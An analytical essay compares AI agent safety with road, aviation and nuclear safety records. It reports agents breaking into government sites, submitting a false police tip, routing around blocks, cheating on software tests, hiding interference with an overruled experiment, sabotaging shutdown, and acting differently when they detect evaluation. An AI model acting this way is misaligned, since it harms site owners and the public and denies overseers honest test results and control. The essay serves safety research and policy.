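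The companies could withdraw without explanation before approving any disclosures, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These limits are more likely to have hidden bad behaviour than to have exaggerated it, but a list of 44 known incidents can't show how often such incidents happen.

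Cheating can make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

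Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, so the reassurance probably deserves less weight than the unflattering finding about cheating.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on blocked routes. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult programming tasks, three times each, all from real projects whose developers had since published a solution. Gui cut off the internet and removed all traces of later work, so the models could read the old code but had no solution to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway. Typically, a model began honestly, got stuck, searched the project's records for the answer, and then searched the rest of the computer. In one run, a model tried to download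 the published solution, checked that the failure wasn't temporary, looked for the solution elsewhere, and finally worked out the fix itself.

These runs fit all three tests well. The searches served the task, they were rare when the task was easy, and they continued by other means when one source turned out to be empty. However, Gui doesn't mention telling the models not to look for a published solution, so some of what he counts as cheating might be considered acceptable research in an ordinary office. None of the searches succeeded, and he tested no models from OpenAI's GPT series.

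The behaviour also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 did almost none of this searching, and Gui regards its one flagged action as ordinary engineering. Anthropic found similar variation when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to do so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true.

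In the incidents so far, the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents that work against their operators. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and its manager had overruled it and restricted where it could post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. One other model hid its interference once, and the remaining ten never did, though many interfered openly.

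The researchers had refined the scenario until it produced striking failures, partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. The results therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show how common it is or which company's models are safest. METR gave artificial demonstrations like this little weight in its own assessment.

Rates in everyday use appear to be much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety documents, reports that monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. That could still mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs, and monitors miss some. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives one researcher's impression that models chase the appearance of success much more in daily work than companies' documents suggest. Most outputs involve no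 serious obstacle, so the overall rate can be low even if the rate on the hardest tasks is high. Someone judging a particular deployment needs the rate for tasks like those the model will do there.

### Whether "goal" is too human a word

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more careful version of Ferguson's complaint about "anthropomorphizing" AI tools. They argue that researchers often describe AI behaviour in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, when the evidence supports only a description of what the system did. In one example, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. Some took this for self-preservation, but a follow-up traced much of it to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

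Researchers tested a tool meant to detect deception inside a model, and it often flagged harmless text, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a dishonest line. In another experiment, they rescored the same set of answers and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, depending on which AI judge and cutoff they used.

Their criticism is a good reason to distrust statements about what a model wanted or believed. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic stated that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, but later conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

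Investigators can use the three tests without settling what the model believed. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a system does, what its behaviour leads to, and why the behaviour happens. For the third kind, researchers have to intervene and rule out other explanations. An agent's log is evidence of the first kind. Adding or removing an obstacle is an intervention, so it can support a narrow claim about causes, for example that an agent searched elsewhere because a website blocked it. It can't show that the agent felt frustrated or cared about the answer.

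Gupta and colleagues accept that goal-directedness might emerge from optimisation in both living things and machines, so calling it a human trait would assume the conclusion. The shutdown example also supports the tests. The follow-up removed the case for self-preservation, but an agent that sabotages a shutdown to finish its task is still pursuing a goal. Whatever the behaviour is called, an engineer who wants the off switch to work needs to know about it.

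### Whether the tests need a consistent maximiser

Another objection is that AI systems aren't coherent enough to have goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts with a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best promotes one fixed ranking of outcomes. No physical system can do this perfectly because the calculations are too hard, so she uses the term pseudo-agent for anything that pushes towards particular goals without being a perfect maximiser. Humans are pseudo-agents, and a thermostat is a very simple one.

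Grace also describes weak pseudo-agents, which work more like a huge collection of reflexes. A robot could tidy a house using rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" without searching for a better method. Such a system shouldn't find "new and strange routes" to its result. She guessed in 2022 that the AI systems of the time were closer to this than to maximisers.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models, which learned largely by imitating people, don't behave like the imaginary machine that turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. It cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined the claim that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather power and resist shutdown. Gallow found "grains of truth" in the claim but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome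 was a vast overstatement.

None of this undermines the tests, because a system can try a second route without maximising anything, as a person does when they find the front door locked and go round to the back. Gallow's argument is about what rational agents in general would do, whereas the tests are about what one agent did on one task.

Grace's weak pseudo-agents are a harder case. Gui noticed that different models used similar sequences of commands, and he thinks they had learned a shortcut from training exercises that accidentally contained the answers. If he is right, an agent that tries four routes may be working through a list it already knows instead of inventing new ones. The difference matters because an engineer can block every route on a short list, but not if the agent keeps finding new ones. To tell which it is, a tester would need an obstacle unlike any in the model's training,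 and outsiders seldom know what that training contained.

The coherence objection does limit what a positive result can show. An agent that gets round a block to finish a task may have no plans beyond that task, and passing the three tests is not evidence that it would try to seize power. But AI Frontiers also warned in 2025 that newer training methods, which reward correct answers instead of imitation, might make models pursue results in less human-like ways. The growing gap that Højmark and colleagues measured during o3's training is consistent with that warning.

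Inconsistency doesn't make an agent safe. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder it had just read but usually ignored one from three turns earlier. A single-minded maximiser wouldn't behave this way, but engineers still have to build barriers that hold when the agent persists.

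## Checking whether crash statistics and tests carry over

Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, when drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, puts the rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A government can compare that rate with an earlier year's and judge whether a new kind of car is safer than the old ones.

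Crash statistics are easy to use partly because miles are a natural measure of exposure, the amount of activity against which people count accidents. Roads are also similar enough that driving on some of them is decent evidence about driving on others. Anyone who expects statistics to show that AI agents are as safe as cars assumes that agents have something equivalent. The driverless car is the best place to start because it is the car comparison closest to an AI agent. Software chooses the steps, and nobody sits at the wheel.

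### Waymo's record and its limits

The designers of a driverless car write down its operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend it to drive. A domain might include the mapped streets of one city, in darkness and rain but not in snow. The company can test the car in those conditions, and a regulator can issue a permit for them. In any other conditions, the car should stop safely or not set out.

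Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, which works out to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate.

These are the company's own figures, but the method is good. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, uses reports that federal rules require it to file, and publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. It also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The human rate is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a careless choice of comparison could easily create or hide a large difference.

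The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at roughly 74% instead of 82%.

An independent study also favours Waymo, except in Austin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin, one of the four. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both results may be right, because the two analyses count different crashes over different periods, but a good average can hide a bad result in one city.

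Waymo's record is evidence only about the conditions its cars drove in. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

A road closure can put a car outside its domain, the written list of conditions it is designed to drive in, even on a road it has driven before. Lanes that were suitable on Monday can be unsuitable on Tuesday because of some cones and a patrol car. The domain therefore protects people only if the software can detect when the car has left it. The list is still useful, because a regulator can remove one item, such as freeways, without changing the rest of the service. Nobody has drawn up a comparable list for an agent with access to the whole internet, so a regulator who wanted to impose a similar restriction would first have to work out what to remove.

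### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how far driverless cars would have to go, without killing anyone, to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Let *F* be the chance of a death on any given mile, so that the chance of getting through the mile without one is *R* = 1 − *F*. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* miles without a death is *R<sup>n</sup>*. The confidence that *n* such miles provide is

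C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup>, which rearranges to n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At the human rate, *F* is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, the calculation is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance would be surprising unless the car was safer. This doesn't mean that a car with such a record has a 95% chance of being safer than a human driver. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the number of death-free miles needed to rule out a given death rate per mile is about 3 divided by that rate.

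A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, to measure a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% rather than show that it falls below a limit. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before companies put them on sale.

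Ten years later, Waymo's total is just short of 275 million miles. The comparison is rough, because the national death rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while a car limited to certain places and conditions should be compared with human driving in those same places and conditions. Injury rates are much easier to measure because injuries are much more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without a reported injury. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than any evidence about deaths alone could yet be.

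### The same formula for an agent

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent causes a serious incident in fewer than one task in a million. The agent would have to run ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999), or about 3 million, tasks without an incident.

That looks far easier than testing a car, because a service that handled a million tasks a day would finish in three days. At a rate just under the limit, though, it could still expect nearly one serious incident every day. The difficulty with applying the formula to agents is that it assumes the chance of an incident is the same on every task and that no task's outcome affects another's. These assumptions are only approximately true of driving, and much less true of agents.

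One reason is that companies keep changing the model. Waymo changes its software too, and it doesn't rely on the crash record alone to justify a new release. It first prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the new version poses no unreasonable risk. An AI company would need a similar argument that an old model's record applies to a new one, because behavior can change a lot between models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, and its successor in about 30%. That change was an improvement, but a later one could make the model more dangerous.

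A model can also become less reliable even if no one modifies it, because its surroundings change. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by a former adviser to the US road safety agency, describes a Cruise driverless car that ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended using the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Models that use websites are probably more exposed to this problem, because websites change far more often than buses do.

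Tasks also differ much more than miles. Suppose an agent meets an access block on one task in 1,000, and oversteps in one of every 1,000 such cases. Its overall rate is one in a million, so it could plausibly complete 3 million tasks with only a few oversteps. If a customer gives it a job where every task involves a block, its rate becomes one in 1,000. Waymo can correct for the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco because the police and highway authorities have recorded crashes and traffic there for years. Nobody has equivalent records for the kinds of work people give agents.

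People don't agree on what to count when they measure AI failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counts sessions, meaning stretches of work with a coding agent. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% as well. Other researchers count outputs. If each session contained 200 outputs and 2% of sessions contained a single bad one, a company could truthfully publish a failure rate of 2% of sessions or 0.01% of outputs.

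An incident rate depends heavily on which activity is counted, as Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no more of similar severity, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger collection included so much activity in which a break-in was never likely. A crash rate per hour would fall in the same way if it included the hours cars spend parked.

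Independence is probably the weakest assumption. Human drivers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, so they rarely fail together. Copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever misleads one may mislead them all. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company.

This can make a clean record much weaker evidence. Suppose the 3 million tasks consist of 300 kinds of situation, each repeated 10,000 times, and the agent either always handles a given kind or always fails at it. The company then has 300 independent observations, not 3 million. By the shortcut, 300 clean results rule out only a failure rate above 3/300, or 1%. Real agents vary somewhat from run to run, so the record would count as somewhere between 300 and 3 million independent observations.

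Driverless cars share this weakness to some degree. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, explains that Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer, and cars stopped in clusters at dark junctions. Nobody was hurt, since stopping is usually a safe way for a car to fail. Waymo's cars also got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night. But years of ordinary driving would not have shown how the fleet behaves when many cars need help at once, because only a few did at any one time.

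Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, uses the episode to argue that people hold machines to an unfair standard. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and that seldom makes the news. His complaint is reasonable for driverless cars, because Waymo can compare them with human drivers on similar streets. It is harder to support for AI agents, because nobody has measured how often a human researcher who is asked for statistics breaks into a government website. Office workers may also snoop, guess and delete the wrong files, but without that figure nobody can tell whether an agent is safer than the person it replaces.

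### Two accidents on the open internet

Two accidents caused by agents on the internet in the summer of 2026 would have been missing from any statistics compiled at the time, because the affected organisations did not know about them.

The better known is the Australian break-in. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines, and the agent gained access to files that were not public. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June.

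The harm appears to have been small. According to OpenAI, the agent reached combined health statistics and file names, and there was no sign that it reached anyone's personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). The agent also visited three other Australian government sites without breaching them. In late September, investigators were still checking whether it had altered anything.

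People took much longer to find out about the break-in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing its models' activity. OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, and the national cyber security centre received the report five days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public later that month and criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox.

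Anthropic disclosed the other accident in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, such as submitting sensitive forms and reaching data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the four earlier break-ins.

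One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in the form as though it might know something about a real killing.

| | Medicare statistics | Philadelphia police |
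|---|---|---|
| Task | Research public spending on medicines | Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages |
| Outcome | Access to files that were not public | A false tip about an unsolved murder |
| Known harm | No sign of access to personal data | None to the investigation, because the site marked the tip as spam |
| Date | 18 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| When the company told the government or police | 10 September, after 84 days | 7 October, after 81 days |

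Neither task was dangerous in itself, and a safety officer who sorted tasks by subject would probably have put both in the lowest-risk category. The danger came from the surroundings, which the developer in the Philadelphia case had chosen at random. That is the opposite of defining an operational design domain.

The delays also create a problem for the formula, which assumes that someone notices every incident. About a third of car crashes with injuries are missing from police records, even though these crashes leave visible damage and often have witnesses. A false tip in a spam folder leaves almost nothing to notice. Anthropic also didn't discover one of its earlier break-ins, which took place in January 2026, until August.

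A company that misses some of its incidents needs more tasks to support the same claim. If it notices a fraction *d* of its incidents, the rate of noticed incidents is *dF*, and the number of tasks it needs without a noticed incident rises to about 3/(*dF*). A company that notices one in ten would therefore need 30 million such tasks to support a claim of fewer than one incident in a million. But it would first have to know *d*, which is hard because it can't count the incidents it missed. It could estimate *d* by planting fake incidents and seeing how many its monitors catch, though the estimate would be too high if the fakes were more obvious than real incidents.

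*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. In effect, the company narrowed the domain, much as a regulator might keep driverless cars off freeways. An agent that can reach only a copy of a police website can't send the police a false tip. But customers will use the agent on the real internet, and the company now has to predict how it will behave there from tests in an imitation.

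### Crash tests and AI evaluations

Carmakers also rely on imitations of real crashes. Engineers drive a car into a barrier with dummies in the seats and measure the forces on the dummies. They can test simpler parts without the whole car. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain airbags, which engineers check for inflation time and filling at various temperatures before trying them in laboratory crashes. A few tests can reveal a lot because engineers understand the physics and know the range of conditions, and because steel bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road.

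An AI safety evaluation places a model in a situation and records whether it does the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a claim about a model's safety is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's own testing before the break-ins had a gap, because it had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added a new test, as crash testers can when they find a gap in theirs. But a model, unlike a car, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it.

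There is some evidence that this happens. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to work out whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. This correlation doesn't prove that the stated belief caused the behaviour, because something else in a run, such as how alarming the model's plan already was, could have influenced both.

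Newer models may be more prone to changing their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether to expect the model to behave better or worse in real use.

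It isn't obvious whether AI models behave better in safety evaluations or in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared what six models did when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations.

Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its performance substantially if the information was correct and reduced it substantially if it was false. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose. So whether a model behaves well probably depends on more than whether it knows it is being watched. For example, a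 model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of determination might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

The finding that a company's models do better in real use depends on matching real decisions to those in the tests. It also concerns average success, while the accidents that matter most are rare, so it may be less reassuring than it seems. A model can also mistake real use for a test, like a crash-test driver who thinks a public road is the test track. Mythos 5 did this when it treated the real internet as a simulation.

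The closest case involving cars is Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

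The regulators' tests accurately measured what the cars did in the laboratory but were almost useless as evidence of what the cars did elsewhere. An AI evaluation can fail in the same way if the model detects that it is being tested. This is one of the most useful car comparisons for a legislator who thinks a pass mark proves safety.

The Volkswagen comparison is misleading about blame, though, because people wrote the cheat into the software. Engineers decided which signs of a test the software should detect and how it should respond. Investigators could therefore look for the instructions in the code and for the employees who had approved them. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and two of its employees went to prison there.

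An AI model can learn from its training what tests look like, and training can reinforce different behaviour in tests without any engineer intending it. Nobody may have written code for that behaviour or approved it. It would be unfair to call the developer a cheat for the behaviour alone, but much fairer if the developer knows that its model treats tests differently and still presents the scores as a guide to real use. Anthropic published its 43% figure, which Volkswagen's managers would have been unlikely to do, even if cheema is right that Anthropic should have published more.

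Volkswagen's case also suggests a remedy for AI, which is to compare evaluations with real use. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy before the regulators did, by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap between evaluations and real use. This should work well for common behaviour. Volkswagen's cars polluted more than they had in tests on practically every trip, so a few long drives were enough to expose the problem. But if an agent does something seriously harmful on one task in a million, someone who checks 3,000 real tasks has about a 0.3% chance of seeing it.

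## Judging whether accidents can teach what to fix

Tests can't reveal every rare way an AI agent might do harm, just as they couldn't for cars. Carmakers sold cars anyway, people died in crashes, and engineers and governments then fixed many of the causes. People who compare AI with cars often expect AI to become safe in the same way. That depends on whether AI accidents share the features that made car crashes so instructive.

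### How American roads became safer

In 1923, the first year with an estimate of how far Americans drove, motor vehicles killed 18.65 people for every 100 million miles driven. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts the figure for 2023 at 1.38, or 93% lower. At the 1923 rate, about 614,000 people would have died on the mileage Americans drove in 2024, compared with the 42,789 deaths the National Safety Council counted.

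| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 |
| 1960 | 5.06 |
| 1965 | 5.30 |
| 1975 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 2.08 |
| 2011 | 1.10 |
| January to June 2026 | 1.02 |

The figures from 1960 to 2011 come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The latest is an estimate in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The 1923 figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the National Safety Council, which also counts deaths away from public roads and deaths up to a year after a crash.

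Much of the fall came before the federal government regulated car design. The rate dropped by roughly 73% between 1923 and 1960, probably because of better roads, traffic lights, driving licences and brakes. It then rose slightly until 1965, the year before Congress passed the safety act, and fell by about four-fifths over the next 50 years.

Seat belts account for a good part of the later fall. 24/7 Wall St. (2022) cites official estimates that belts saved 195 lives in 1966 and more than 17,000 by 2005. Most of that gain came from more people wearing them. Crashes provided the evidence for seat belts, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. But most of the benefit came only after states began requiring adults to wear belts, starting with New York in 1984.

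Progress can also reverse. The US death rate per mile rose by 15% between 2019 and 2023. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the latest rate is the lowest since 2014, so American roads are only now about as safe as they were then.

People could learn from car crashes because crashes were frequent enough to show patterns and small enough for the country to survive each one. Crashes were also hard to hide, and investigators could usually trace the harm to a cause, such as a steering column that impaled the driver. Fixes also kept working. A column that collapses safely in one year's cars will do so in the next year's, because the steel hasn't changed.

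### Whether agents meet the same conditions

Minor accidents with agents are frequent. AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds* reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' reports from the social media platform X. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, so people paying more attention may explain part of the increase.

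Small accidents can teach us how to prevent large ones if they share the same causes. Car crashes often do, since a steering fault that dents a bumper at 10 mph can kill someone at 60. An AI agent that deletes a file and one that breaks into a company's systems may share a tendency to push past obstacles, in which case studying the deletion could help prevent the break-in. But some behaviour may appear only in models that are more capable or have wider access, so studying small accidents in other models would not reveal it.

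Accidents with agents are much less visible than car crashes. The US government has taken an annual census of road deaths since 1975, which records the type of crash, vehicle and road (IIHS, *Fatality Facts 2024*, 2026). There is no such census for agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the public heard about them in October.

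The rules for reporting AI incidents have gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting. GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

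Aviation is a good precedent for counting near misses. Airliners crash too rarely for people to learn enough from crashes alone, so since 1976 the United States has run a confidential scheme through which pilots report mistakes, including ones that hurt nobody. Pilots who report get some protection from penalties. GovAI similarly suggests testing legal protection for AI companies that report early and candidly.

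Visibility is probably the easiest condition to improve, because it depends mostly on rules and record-keeping. Hoefer reports that a White House task force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

Making a fix last is harder. Some fixes for agents do last, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, which protects a database whichever model sends the command to delete it. Fixes inside a model are less dependable. A developer can retrain a model that has misbehaved and see it pass the relevant tests, but the model may have learned only to pass them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is hard to rule out for the alignment tests that companies publish, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human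 control.

A carmaker can put the same steering column in a new car and measure how it collapses, but an AI developer that reuses its training exercises on a new model has to find out again what the model learned from them. The lessons of an AI accident are therefore more likely to last if somebody turns them into limits on what any agent can do than if they are used only to train one model.

### Looking for the cause

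After an accident involving an AI agent, investigators can look for the decisions and permissions that let it happen, and for the reason the model was disposed to act as it did. At PocketOS, finding the first took little more than a log and a list of permissions. The second is much harder to find, and METR addressed it in a proposal of 28 July 2026.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it tried to deceive anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look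 for the cause, asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause or only this instance.

Air-crash inquiries are the obvious model. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency that would investigate AI incidents roughly as the NTSB investigates crashes, a case summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, airlines must preserve wreckage and records, and investigators can talk to employees and hire outside experts. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the only outsiders who had examined the Hugging Face intrusion did so with OpenAI's consent.

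AI investigators have better evidence than crash investigators in one respect, because they can restart a model from the same state as often as they like and change one thing each time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Crash investigators can do this only crudely and at great expense. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights until the cabin split. The test identified metal fatigue, and aircraft makers everywhere learned from it.

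Investigators can re-run an accident only if they have the exact version of the model, everything it had read, and either the systems it was acting on or a convincing imitation of them. By the time anyone notices the accident, the developer may have replaced the model, or a website it used may have changed. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify what data developers must keep.

Re-running a model can also show what triggers a behaviour without showing where the tendency came from. The engineers who tested the Comet could see from the torn metal where a crack had started. A language model has no equivalent part to inspect, because the tendency is spread across billions of numbers, none of which has malfunctioned. An agent's own records, including its written reasoning, may be unreliable, so investigators have to check them against logs that the agent couldn't alter.

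To find causes in training, METR suggests using AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the data, retrain the model and see how its behaviour changes. Ablation would provide the best evidence, much like rebuilding an aircraft without the suspect part. But retraining a large model many times would be expensive, and removing one set of exercises might make no difference if several others taught the same habit.

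Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. It has a stake in this, since it is becoming such an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on who does the testing.

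An AI developer has good reasons to limit investigators' access, because its training methods are valuable and a stolen model could be dangerous. Arnold and Llerena would accept legal protection for confidential information, clear triggers for opening an investigation, and a single lead agency. But unless investigators have some power to compel evidence, a developer can decline an investigation or narrow its questions, which an airline can't do after a crash. The developers that expect the worst findings have the most reason to resist in these ways.

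### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents that no single failure explains, which suggests that not every investigation will find a root cause. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they are common or acceptable.

Two features make a system prone to these accidents. One is complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next so quickly that operators have no time to stop and think. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, because a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts anything else. An assembly line is tightly coupled but easy to understand. Perrow was most worried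 about systems with both features, such as nuclear plants.

Three Mile Island shows how the two combine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because someone had left two valves closed after a test. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the signal to open the valve had stopped, but operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

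All this happened within about 15 seconds. Cooling water then escaped through the stuck valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile the operators, misled by the full tank, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The plant could have coped with any one of these failures. But after the first few seconds, nobody in the control room knew which combination had occurred.

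Perrow thought that safety devices could make a system less safe by adding parts that can interact. He also thought that complex interactions require operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central rules, and that an organisation can't fully have both.

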